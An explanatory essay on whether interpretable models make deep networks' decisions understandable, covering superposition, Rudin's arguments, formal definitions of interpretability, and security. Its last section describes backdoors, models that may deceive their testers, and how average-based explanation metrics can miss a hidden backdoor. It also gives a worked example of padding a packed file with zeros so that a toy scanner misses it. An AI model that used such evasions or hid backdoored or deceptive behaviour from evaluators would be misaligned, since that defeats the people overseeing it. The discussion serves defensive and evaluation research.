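# Can Interpretable Models Make the Decisions of Deep Networks Understandable in Practice?

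## What an interpretable model is

In machine learning, a model is a function that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into the name of an animal, or a file into a label of "safe" or "suspicious". Training fits the model to examples by adjusting its numbers, called parameters. A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it gets from input to output. Most people would consider a credit score with a dozen terms interpretable. A deep neural network, with millions or billions of parameters, is the standard example of a black box, the opposite of an interpretable model.

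Researchers have tried to close this gap by building deep networks that people can read and by rewriting or explaining the ones they can't. It is still unclear whether people given a readable model actually understand its decisions, and whether that understanding is enough for security, where somebody may have hidden a behaviour in the model or may be searching for an input that fools it.

### A score worked by hand

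The word "interpretable" has no agreed technical meaning. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers claimed the property for their models without saying what it was. One thing people mean by it is transparency, an understanding of how the model works, and he split this into three senses:

- Simulatability concerns the whole model. A person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output.
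- Decomposability concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. People understand how it behaves and can prove, for instance, that it will settle on a single solution.

A made-up score for flagging suspicious files illustrates all three, though real scanners are far more elaborate. A file gets 2 points if it lacks a valid digital signature, 3 points if its code is packed (compressed or encrypted so that nobody can read it until it runs), and 1 point for each call that writes into another program's memory.

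score = 2 × unsigned + 3 × packed + 1 × memory-writing calls

The scanner flags any file with 5 points or more. An unsigned, packed file with one memory-writing call scores 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the scanner flags it. The same file with a valid signature scores 4 and passes. Anyone can calculate the score on paper, so it is simulatable. It is also decomposable, because every term has a plain meaning and every weight is a number of points. If an analyst fits the weights to labelled files with a standard method, such as logistic regression with a small penalty on large weights, the error has a single lowest point and the fitting procedure will find it.

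If the score grows to 5,000 terms, one for each system function a file might call and each short string of bytes it might contain, working out one verdict at five seconds a term takes about seven hours. If only forty of the terms apply to a given file, that verdict takes a few minutes, but the person still can't understand the model as a whole. Lipton noticed the same difference between following one decision and understanding the whole model in decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no questions that end in an answer. A full tree twenty questions deep has about a million possible endings, but any single decision takes only twenty steps.

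Growth also reduces decomposability, though less obviously. A string of bytes has no plain meaning, and a weight depends on which other terms are in the model. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Cases like this led Lipton to doubt that linear models are interpretable merely because they are linear. In the file score, the points for packing could shrink or change sign once the model has a term for how random the bytes look, because packing makes them look random. Only algorithmic transparency is unaffected by growth, and it helps least in explaining why the scanner flagged this particular file.

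### From a score to a deep network

A neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, computes something very like the file score. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In a common design, it then replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. The result is the neuron's activation. A layer is a set of neurons that work side by side, and a deep network stacks many layers, so that the activations of one become the inputs of the next. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is the decision. Engineers choose this layout and the training procedure, but not what any individual neuron will respond to.

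In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier, to see what they respond to. Early layers contain detectors for edges and curves, and later ones for floppy ears, wheels and dog heads. One neuron detects cars by firing when there are windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

Language models use a design called the transformer, which turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers. Every layer adds to that list instead of replacing it. Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and then a block of ordinary neurons works on each token separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the list at any depth therefore equals the starting list plus everything the attention heads and neurons have added so far. This makes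 analysis easier, because researchers can ask what each part contributed to the sum.

A large network is still not simulatable. At five seconds per weight, one person would need about 158 years to work through a network with a billion weights. Lipton granted that "reasonable time" is subjective, but he thought the limits of human cognition confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude, and 158 years is too long by anyone's standard. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) compares the situation to a pseudo-random number generator, whose output nobody can predict in practice even though the code is available and every step is deterministic. Proprietary models are worse because outsiders can't see the code.

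Deep networks also lack algorithmic transparency. Lipton observed that their training methods are powerful but that nobody could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. (He added that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency either.) Whether deep networks have the remaining kind, decomposability, is more complicated.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons are not like the car detector. If they all were, a patient reader could understand even a huge network one neuron at a time. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to activate it contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which led them to rule out the possibility that it detects some subtle property cats and cars share.

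Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron in a language model that may fire for city names, date formats and pieces of program code. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between them harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can examine them one at a time.

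The leading hypothesis for why this happens is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction, a particular mixture of activations across many neurons.

One number can carry two features. Suppose it is the strength of "car" minus the strength of "dog". If an image contains only one of them, the number's sign shows which, and a later layer can recover the car with a ReLU on the number and the dog with a ReLU on its negative. If both appear at equal strength, they cancel, and the number is zero, just as it would be if the image contained neither. So this works well only when the features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that as two such features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers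 almost all of the variation in both, while every linear readout misses at least half of it.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed small networks doing this. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in opposite pairs, like the car and the dog. At 90%, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so reading one also picks up about 31% of its neighbour's value (the cosine of 72 degrees). This is called interference, and it causes errors in the output unless the network filters it out.

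A real network, InceptionV1, seems to do something similar. It has the clean car detector described above, but the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues think this saves neurons for more important tasks and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

Researchers have not settled how much of the polysemanticity in large models comes from superposition. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks, and four years later Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every feature. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can also look mixed when features don't overlap, if the features' directions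 are rotated away from the individual neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that one neuron is enough to show polysemanticity, but showing superposition conclusively requires finding more features than neurons.

Measurement error may also explain part of the effect. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard polysemanticity scores to inputs containing words with several meanings, such as "bank" (financial or river). For neurons that scored as polysemantic, about 57% of the activating input pairs shared a word form and did not involve a genuinely different concept.

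None of this makes individual neurons interpretable, but it does affect how the problem might be fixed. Barez and colleagues regard superposition as something that ordinary network designs permit, which suggests that a different design could restrict it.

### Four things that go by one name

People use the word "interpretable" for four quite different things, and evidence about one of them often says little about the others.

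The oldest interpretable models are small ones, such as lists of rules, linear scores like the one for files, and short decision trees. A person can read the model itself, but a small model can only capture simple patterns. Gambhir and colleagues rank formulas with a few fitted parameters at the readable end, simple trees a little below and deep networks near the bottom, though they warn that the ranking is subjective.

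Engineers make a deep network interpretable by design by constraining its structure before or during training so that people can follow its computation. A prototype network scores an image by its similarity to stored parts of training images. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named human concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then decides from those predictions alone. A weight-sparse transformer is a language model trained with almost all of its weights fixed at zero. Barez and colleagues would reserve "interpretable by design" for constraints on structure such as weight sparsity, and they class concept bottlenecks separately, but all three kinds of network are built with a readable part. Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2021), in *Towards Fully Interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, found that most of the image classifiers they reviewed end in a weighted sum of learned features.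 This final step looks much like the file score, except that the network has learned the terms, and Wickramanayake and colleagues saw that some of them did not match any concept a person would recognise.

A readable stand-in is a second model that imitates an existing network. It can be a surrogate model, such as a decision tree trained to reproduce the network's outputs, or a replacement model, in which researchers swap parts of the network's internals for more readable parts trained to imitate them. Usually the original network still makes the decisions while people study the stand-in, but sometimes the stand-in makes the decisions instead. Gambhir and colleagues report that particle physicists commonly distil opaque networks into fast, interpretable models for the Large Hadron Collider's trigger system, which has to choose very quickly which collisions to record.

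Post-hoc explanations leave the network unchanged and use a separate method to explain its decisions after training. The explanation may be a heat map of the pixels that mattered (a saliency map), a sentence, or a set of similar past cases. Lipton remarked that people's explanations of their own choices are also of this sort, since deciding and explaining may be distinct processes. Post-hoc methods appeal largely because they don't reduce the network's accuracy. But different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and Barez and colleagues note that some are insensitive to the model's parameters, which is a reason to doubt that they explain the model.

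When people read a small model, or a network designed to be interpretable, they are reading the model that makes the decisions. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the network and only stands in for it, unless the explanation is used to make the decisions instead. Someone has to check the explanation against the network.

### Faithfulness, ablation and circuits

An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation that the model actually performs. It can be convincing without being faithful. Suppose an analyst says that the scanner flagged the 6-point file because the file writes into another program's memory. This sounds right because malicious programs do that, but it is the only term that could be removed without changing the verdict. Without it, the score is still 5 and the file is still flagged. Without the points for packing the score drops to 3, and without the points for the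 missing signature it drops to 4, so the file passes in both cases.

Ablation means removing a part and seeing what changes. In a neural network, researchers set a neuron's activation to zero, or freeze it at its average value, then run the network again and compare the outputs. This gives causal evidence, which watching a neuron fire does not, but it can still mislead. For example, an unsigned, packed file with three memory-writing calls scores 8. Removing any one of the three terms lowers the score to 6 or 5, but the file is still flagged, so a careless analyst could conclude that no term matters. Something similar can happen in neural networks. Barez and colleagues mention the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network make up for the part that researchers have disabled.

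Wickramanayake and colleagues thought it intuitive that networks designed to be interpretable would give faithful explanations, but they wanted evidence. Only one paper they reviewed, by Melis and Jaakkola in 2018, had tested whether the explanations were faithful to the model's decisions.

A circuit is a small part of a network, including its connections, that carries out a particular behaviour. For example, the wheel and window detectors that feed the car detector form a circuit. Olah and colleagues traced a larger one across four layers of InceptionV1, where separate pathways for dog heads facing left and facing right inhibit each other and then merge into neurons that respond to both. Circuits are appealing because claims about them can be shown to be false. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will do. Olah and colleagues used only their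 understanding of the curve detectors to set all the weights of a new version by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations and tests the explanation by intervening on them. In language models, one common approach is to look for the smallest set of components, called a circuit, that reproduces the model's performance on a set of test prompts. Barez and colleagues caution that a circuit may capture only some of the computation behind a behaviour. Most current methods explain how a model produced a single token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains much harder to trace.

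## Whether a readable model is an understood one

Researchers use ablations and circuit analysis when they already have a network that nobody can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people who make high-stakes decisions should instead use models that are interpretable by design, because explanations of black boxes are unreliable and readable models are often just as accurate. Other writers doubt that being able to read a model amounts to understanding it.

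### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that reproduces most of a black box's behaviour. She argues that such a model can't be perfectly faithful, because it would then equal the original and the original would be unnecessary. So the explanation may be wrong for some inputs, and a user can't tell which ones. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, which Rudin thinks is too many for anyone to trust either model.

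An explanation can also match the outputs and get the reasons wrong. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether the police will arrest someone again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replied that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. A linear model can't fit the nonlinear effects of age and criminal history, so it can depend on race just because race correlates with them. She thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations.

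Some explanations leave out too much to be useful. A saliency map, for instance, doesn't show how the network used the pixels it highlights. Rudin gives an example in which the map of evidence for a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map for a transverse flute.

Rudin also has practical complaints about COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors that people enter by hand. If 1% of entries contain a typing error and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms contain at least one. The score also ignores how serious the current crime is. Rudin thinks many judges may not know this, though they could see it at once in a readable model.

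Defenders of black boxes sometimes argue that people can't game a model they can't see. Rudin thinks gaming poses little threat to a well-designed score, because people raise it by improving what it measures. Credit scores don't always work this way. Lipton pointed out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, which makes them no better at repaying.

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations that try to copy the whole model. For the 6-point file from the made-up scanner, the statement "This file would have passed with a valid signature" is true, and anyone could discover it by changing the input, without seeing the formula. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, describe such "counterfactual" explanations in general as truthful about the model's behaviour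 but partial. Rudin's argument is therefore strong against surrogate models, but weaker against narrow statements that people can test on the model itself. She also objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin's claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, roughly a table whose columns mean something. She wrote that on such data, after preprocessing, deep networks often do no better than simple models like logistic regression. She draws on her work in criminal justice, healthcare, energy reliability and financial risk.

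Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules that had similar error rates to COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes, and one won a prize. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Interpreting the results helped more than changing the algorithm, because it exposed problems in the data that the team could correct.

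An algorithm called CORELS found the three rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for each rule. With λ at 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Such problems are hard in general, but CORELS found the best possible list for the Florida data in under a minute.

Rudin also gave a theoretical reason to expect accurate, readable models in other domains. A finite data set often can't single out one best model, and she calls the models that come close to the best accuracy the Rashomon set. If this set is large and its members make diverse predictions, some of them are probably close to a simpler function, so the set probably contains a readable model too. The argument depends on the set being large. Rudin suspects that it often is, because very different algorithms tend to score about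 the same on the same data. But she reports this pattern for tabular data, so it is weak evidence about images or text.

For images, she relies on prototype networks, which she reported were about as accurate as the networks they came from. She had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, though she acknowledged that some might exist.

### From understood parts to an understood whole

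Rudin's readable models stay readable only while they are small. Lipton thought large linear models, rule lists and trees could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also noted that a weight means little if the input it multiplies is anonymous or heavily engineered.

The point about inputs matters for Rudin's accuracy claim because she compares models after preprocessing. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, reports Lipton's further warning that linear models may need engineered inputs to compete with complex ones, which makes them less interpretable. In an extreme case, the file score would have a single input called "suspicion", which a neural network calculates, and anyone could follow the last step but would learn nothing from it. Rudin rules this out by insisting on meaningful features, but her claim then depends on whether the task has such features.

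People can understand every part of a model and how the parts combine, yet still not understand the model as a whole. For the three-term file score, understanding the parts is enough. But suppose that a decision tree first tests whether a file is larger than one megabyte, then on both branches tests whether the code is packed, and flags the file if it is. Each test is clear, but size never affects the verdict, and a reader discovers this only by comparing the branches. Sokol and Vogt cite a 2022 study by Bell and colleagues in which people who looked at a drawing of a tree tended to pick the feature at the root as the most important, although it isn't always.

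A readable model can also have too many parts to be understood, even if each part is clear. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, researchers can inspect every weight and operation, so they have a complete description of the network. Yet neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew felt they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

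Two games illustrate the problem. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player can avoid ever losing by following just three rules. No such short list of rules is known for Go. People have long tried to write one, but whichever rules they include, the ones they leave out still contain a lot of information about how to play better.

Lillicrap and Kording expect networks with human-like abilities to resemble Go, because such networks have to store a great many facts about the world that don't follow from one another. For example, balloons can be rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song is about red ones, but no short principle generates all these facts. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and people couldn't read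 even the compressed versions. Lillicrap and Kording concluded that, for now, people understand the code that trains a network much better than the resulting network.

This conclusion assumes that understanding requires a short description, but Lillicrap and Kording say only that it has so far. An encyclopaedia has no short description, yet a reader can look up balloons and understand the entry. Sokol and Vogt make a similar point about large trees and long sums, which people can study one part at a time. People might be able to question a network the same way, even if they could never grasp all of it, provided that they can separate its parts cleanly. Polysemantic neurons are a problem largely because they prevent this separation.

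Lillicrap and Kording also suggested a test. If researchers had a good language for describing trained networks, they could use it to write a powerful network without training it. The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues set by hand meet this test, but only for one family of neurons in one image classifier. Lillicrap and Kording thought that people might eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet, or that somebody might prove this impossible.

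### Whether the labels are true

Even a small model can mislead if its labels are wrong. Wentworth (2022) argued this in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, using a well-known causal diagram. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The labels make the diagram easy to read, but they play no part in the mathematics. Replacing every label with a random string leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and the same mathematics could describe what affects a person's sleep. Wentworth thinks interpretability is the problem of connecting a model's internal variables to things in the world, and on this view a variable labelled "tree" is as hard to check as a neuron.

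The file score could fail in this way if the scanner labels code as packed whenever its bytes look random. A program that contains a compressed photograph may then get the 3 points. The arithmetic would be correct, but an analyst who reads "packed" in the report would believe something false about the file.

Accurate labels don't remove the problem entirely. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because these patients had received more aggressive treatment. But if a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have lost that treatment. A doctor could easily read the asthma term but would still need to know how the hospital treated these patients to see the danger.

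Several commenters thought Wentworth's title went too far. One pointed out that a probabilistic model might need far fewer unlabelled parameters than a deep network. With 5 parameters to the network's 5,000, it would obviously be more interpretable, but with a trillion to the network's quadrillion, neither would be interpretable. A researcher in program synthesis cited decision trees that approximate neural networks, and counted it as a victory that people can trace a decision back through the tree. Another commenter thought that logical models have the advantage in showing how their parts produce an output, but not in showing whether their symbols match the world.

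Wentworth agreed that labels are much less reliable in a computer-generated system than in a human-written one of the same size. But he replied that logical models would also have to be generated automatically to solve the problems deep learning solves. His argument seems right for large learned models, but it mostly doesn't apply to small hand-built ones.

Another commenter expected probabilistic models to need about as many parameters as deep networks, unless people already understand the process well enough to constrain the model tightly or the data are too noisy to yield much more. This could reconcile Rudin with Lillicrap and Kording. Age and criminal history may contain so little information about who will be arrested again that three rules capture most of it, whereas photographs contain far more that a model can use.

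### Understanding for whom, and for what

Sokol and Vogt agree with Rudin that separate explanatory models are unsuitable for high-stakes decisions. They add that transparency is necessary for comprehension but not sufficient, and express this with a formula from earlier work by Sokol and Flach:

explainability = reasoning (transparency | context)

To understand a readable model, a person has to reason about what it shows, in a particular situation and with particular background knowledge. An engineer may follow a model that means nothing to a patient. A sparse linear model whose inputs are embeddings (long lists of numbers that another network produced) is transparent, but reasoning won't help a person who can't interpret the inputs. Practice also helps, because people can hold only about seven items in working memory but learn to group several into one with repeated exposure. An analyst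 who reads file scores every day could therefore probably follow a longer one than a newcomer could.

Sokol and Vogt deliberately make no recommendations, and their argument doesn't show how large any of these effects are. Calling a readable model "necessary" for comprehension is also too strong if comprehension includes knowing how a decision could have gone differently, since they accept that a truthful counterfactual can come from a model nobody can read. The claim is more plausible if comprehension means understanding how the model works.

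If understanding depends on the purpose, it may not be the right goal. Räz mentions that the philosopher Krishnan questioned in 2020 whether interpretability is an important problem in its own right. Lipton's discussion of trust gives this doubt some support. If trust just means confidence that a model performs well, accuracy tests can provide it, and interpretability serves no purpose. Lipton thought people ask for interpretability when the test score leaves out something they care about, such as fairness or performance in a new setting. But they could try to measure those things directly.

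People don't always know what to measure. Rudin cites a network for reading chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's condition. She thought that an interpretable model, or even a post-hoc explanation, would have exposed this. A test would have exposed it too, but only if somebody had thought to run one.

Krishnan also thinks that interpretability lacks a clear meaning, and Räz's paper is largely a reply to this kind of scepticism. He asks only whether people grasp the function a trained model computes, and answers separately for different types of model. People grasp a function to the extent that they can, for example, predict roughly how the output will change when they change an input. A linear model helps because a given change in an input has the same effect everywhere, and because each input contributes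 separately to the total. A decision tree helps for different reasons. Räz concludes that interpretability isn't one property, but that people can say clearly what it means for a given type of model.

Räz answers Lipton's point about size by treating interpretability as a matter of degree, with any model becoming less interpretable as it takes more inputs. He grants that a model's weights depend on which inputs it includes, but he treats this as a problem of using a model to understand the world, which he sets aside. That is reasonable for his purpose, but it means his account doesn't cover Wentworth's labels or the asthma patients. He argues that interpretability matters because people need some idea of what a model does before they can ask why it behaves that way or challenge its decisions.

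### Two formal definitions

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define interpretability as agreement between two routes to an answer. In the first, the model processes the input and somebody translates its output into the user's terms. In the second, somebody translates the input and the user works out the answer. The model is interpretable to that user if both routes always lead to the same place:

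τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x

Here m is the model, h is the user's own reasoning and τ is the translation. For the file score, an analyst who knows the rules should reach the scanner's verdict on every file.

The definition accounts for Sokol and Vogt's point about audience, because h can stand for different people. It also allows for degrees of understanding, since the two routes may agree for only some inputs. But it compares only answers, so a user could satisfy it while reasoning quite differently from the model.

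Checking every input is usually impossible, since even an image of 100 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues prove that the check becomes shorter if a small set of concepts carries all the information the task needs and the translation preserves what the concepts mean. For complex tasks, Lillicrap and Kording's argument gives reason to doubt that such a small set exists.

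The definition also does not ensure that labels are right. Barbiero and colleagues describe a model with Latin labels that uses "unum" (one) for images of zero and "nulla" (none) for images of one. If the translation swaps them back, both routes agree and the model meets the definition, but anyone who read the Latin literally would be misled. Ruling this out requires extra information, such as examples that people have labelled.

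A later theory makes the labels an explicit requirement. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, consider a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time to think, and set three conditions:

- Any change to the input that makes a concept apply more strongly in the user's judgement must also raise the model's score for it. If an apple gets bigger, the model's "size" must go up.
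- Any change that leaves all the concepts the same must leave the output the same.
- The output must depend on the concepts in a way the user can reason about. If the user can handle only linear functions, for instance, the output at c must equal the average of the outputs at c + δ and c − δ. The function c² fails, because its average is too high by δ².

The first condition responds to Wentworth, the second to Rudin's worry about faithfulness, and the third to Lipton's complaint about size. With the conditions stated this precisely, we can check how well existing models meet them.

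Interpretable models do poorly at ensuring that their inputs and concepts mean what people think they mean. Barbiero and colleagues report that this match is only assumed in linear models and trees, while in concept-based networks training encourages it but doesn't guarantee it. They also had three pretrained vision-language models rank copies of an image by how red they were. All three deviated significantly from the correct order, and for two of them the answer could depend on which image came first. One of these models ranked the copies perfectly once the researchers gave it a set of reference images sorted by redness.

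The third condition is too easy to meet. A linear function of 5,000 concepts passes the averaging test just as a function of three does, so Lipton's objection still applies unless the user also limits the number of concepts. For example, Steerling-8B, a large language model built around concepts, has about 33,000 that people can supervise. Barbiero and colleagues found that its predictions depend almost entirely on about 500 of them, and they consider even 500 difficult for a person to inspect. Cutting the number to 16 made the predictions worse.

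They also claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design, and that their language models match opaque ones, but their own experiment supports a weaker claim. They trained small language models on simple stories with 623 concepts and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The model that used only concepts had a perplexity more than ten times that of the opaque model. Adding a residual, a second channel for information the concepts miss, closed most of the gap. But people can't read the residual, and it can change the output while every concept stays the same, which violates the second condition. The best of these designs keeps the residual from interfering with how the readable part learns, so people can switch it off and recover a readable model, but that model predicts text about as badly as the one trained with only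 concepts.

### What argument can settle

A single counterexample refutes a general inference. The tree with a useless question at its root shows that people can understand every part of a model without understanding the whole, and the Latin labels show that a model can give the right answers under the wrong names. More experiments could show how often such cases arise and how much harm they do.

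The disagreement about accuracy needs measurements. One of Rudin's policy proposals would supply them by requiring any organisation that introduces a black box for high-stakes decisions to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Mathematicians might one day determine whether complex networks can have short descriptions. Barbiero and colleagues think that researchers can verify their three conditions without asking anyone, but they leave it to user studies to test whether people can predict what a model will do with an input they haven't seen.

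## How much understanding security requires

A doctor or a loan officer mainly needs to understand how a model handles the cases that come up in ordinary work. In security, an attacker chooses the inputs, and an explanation that holds for almost every ordinary input can fail on exactly those.

### What an attacker changes

Suppose an analyst believes that a scanner flags every malicious file of a certain kind, but it actually flags 99.9% of them. Staff who rely on this belief will be wrong about one such file in a thousand. An attacker who can keep submitting files until one passes needs about a thousand random tries, or fewer with some idea of which files the scanner misses. The attacker can then send the same file to everyone who uses the scanner, and it will be missed every time.

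Attackers can often do better than guess. Suppose again that the made-up scanner treats a file as packed if its bytes look random on average across the whole file. An analyst who has checked thousands of ordinary files concludes that the scanner detects packing. An attacker takes the unsigned, packed file that scored 6 and adds a long run of zeros to the end. The packed code still works, but the bytes now look less random on average, so the scanner no longer adds the 3 points for packing and the file passes with a score of 3. The analyst's explanation fitted ordinary files only because hardly anyone pads them with zeros.

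Security engineers start from a threat model, a statement of who might attack a system, what they can do and what needs protection. An outsider may only be able to choose inputs, but someone with access to the training data or the weights can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Some researchers also treat the model itself as a possible adversary, because training might give it a tendency to deceive people. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) compares testing such a model from outside to asking people whether they are terrorists, where the answers may be informative but aren't reliable.

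### Four security tasks

Finding a fault or a shortcut requires the least understanding, because one confirmed example is enough. A researcher who suspects that an X-ray classifier relies on the word "portable" can cover the word and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it does, the researcher has found a fault, even without understanding the rest of the network. The researcher learns much less from a search that finds no faults.

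Predicting what a model will do with hostile inputs is harder. The explanation has to hold for every input an attacker could produce under the threat model, including inputs unlike any in the training data. It doesn't have to cover the whole model, though. For example, if attackers can change a file's contents but can't forge its signature, an analyst can ignore how a file scanner checks signatures.

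Ruling out hidden behaviour requires a claim about the entire model, and a single overlooked mechanism refutes it. Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used to see interpretability as a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He explains why he changed his mind in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Researchers can find evidence for a deceptive circuit, but he asks how they would know they hadn't missed one.

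Explaining an incident afterwards involves only one decision, and investigators know the input if somebody recorded it. *Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, contrasts two kinds of project. In one, people have to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons. In the other, no accident is acceptable, so people need enough transparency to predict the model's behaviour in advance. Explaining one decision may satisfy an accident inquiry without showing whether the accident will happen again.

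*Towards Understanding-Based Safety Evaluations* (Hubinger, 2023) proposes requiring developers to show that they understand a model, in addition to showing that it behaves well in tests, because a deceptive model could pass the tests. This requirement only works if somebody can measure understanding.

### Measuring whether an explanation is good enough

Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging research on a network's internals, and think that a strong method should do well on all of them:

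- Attribution faithfulness: if a method scores how important each part of the network is, the scores match what happens when researchers intervene on those parts.
- Completeness: the parts that researchers have identified account for most of the behaviour.
- Stability: the findings survive changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different random seed or a paraphrased prompt.
- Causal validity: the parts are necessary for the behaviour, sufficient for it and specific to it.
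- Human interpretability: people predict or repair the model better with the explanation than without it.

Completeness is close to what other researchers call coverage, the share of a model's computation or behaviour that an explanation accounts for. One way to measure it is to replace part of a network with a readable reconstruction and see how much of the model's performance survives. Performance here means the loss, the model's average error:

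recovery = (loss after ablation − loss with reconstruction) / (loss after ablation − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2, ablating the part raises it to 10, and the reconstruction brings it down to 2.4. The recovery is 7.6 / 8, or 95%. Now suppose the network also has a backdoor that one prompt in a million triggers, and the reconstruction leaves it out. Even if the omission adds 10 to the loss on that prompt, the average loss rises by only 0.00001. The recovery is still 95%, so we can't tell from it that the backdoor is missing.

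Most of the measures that Barez and colleagues list are averages over a chosen set of prompts, but for security, people also need to know the worst result. They can find it only through a proof or a determined search for failures, and a search can still miss some.

Prediction is a more direct test. Barez and colleagues define an explanation's usefulness as the difference it makes to people's accuracy in predicting the model's behaviour on unseen inputs. If people are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, its usefulness is ten percentage points. In a security test, someone trying to break the explanation should choose those inputs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) suggests something similar. Researchers can use their explanation to craft inputs that should fool the model, or to find the smallest change to a prompt that should stop an unwanted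 behaviour, and then check whether the input or change has the expected effect.

Causal tests are less strict than they look. Barez and colleagues measure necessity as the share of the model's performance lost when researchers ablate the identified parts, and sufficiency as the share that remains when they ablate everything else. The earlier file scored 8, with 2 points for the missing signature, 3 for packing and 3 for memory-writing calls. One analyst explains the verdict by the missing signature and the packing. Those two terms alone reach the threshold of 5, and without them the score is 3, so the explanation gets full marks for both sufficiency and necessity even though it omits the memory-writing calls.

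A second analyst blames the packing and the memory-writing calls, a third blames the missing signature and the memory-writing calls, and both also get full marks. After an incident, all three analysts could write reports that pass the causal tests, each naming a different pair of causes. The complete explanation is that any two of the three terms would have been enough. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, cite a similar problem with post-hoc methods, which give no way to choose between qualitatively different explanations that match the model equally well.

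Stability tests catch a different kind of error. If researchers rerun a method with a new random seed and get different features, the features probably reflect the method more than the network. Ward and Habli also report that some post-hoc explanations change a lot when the input changes slightly. An attacker might be able to use this to make a malicious input look harmless to a human reviewer. But a stable explanation can still be wrong. The analyst who believed the scanner detects packing would have reached the same conclusion from any sample of ordinary files.

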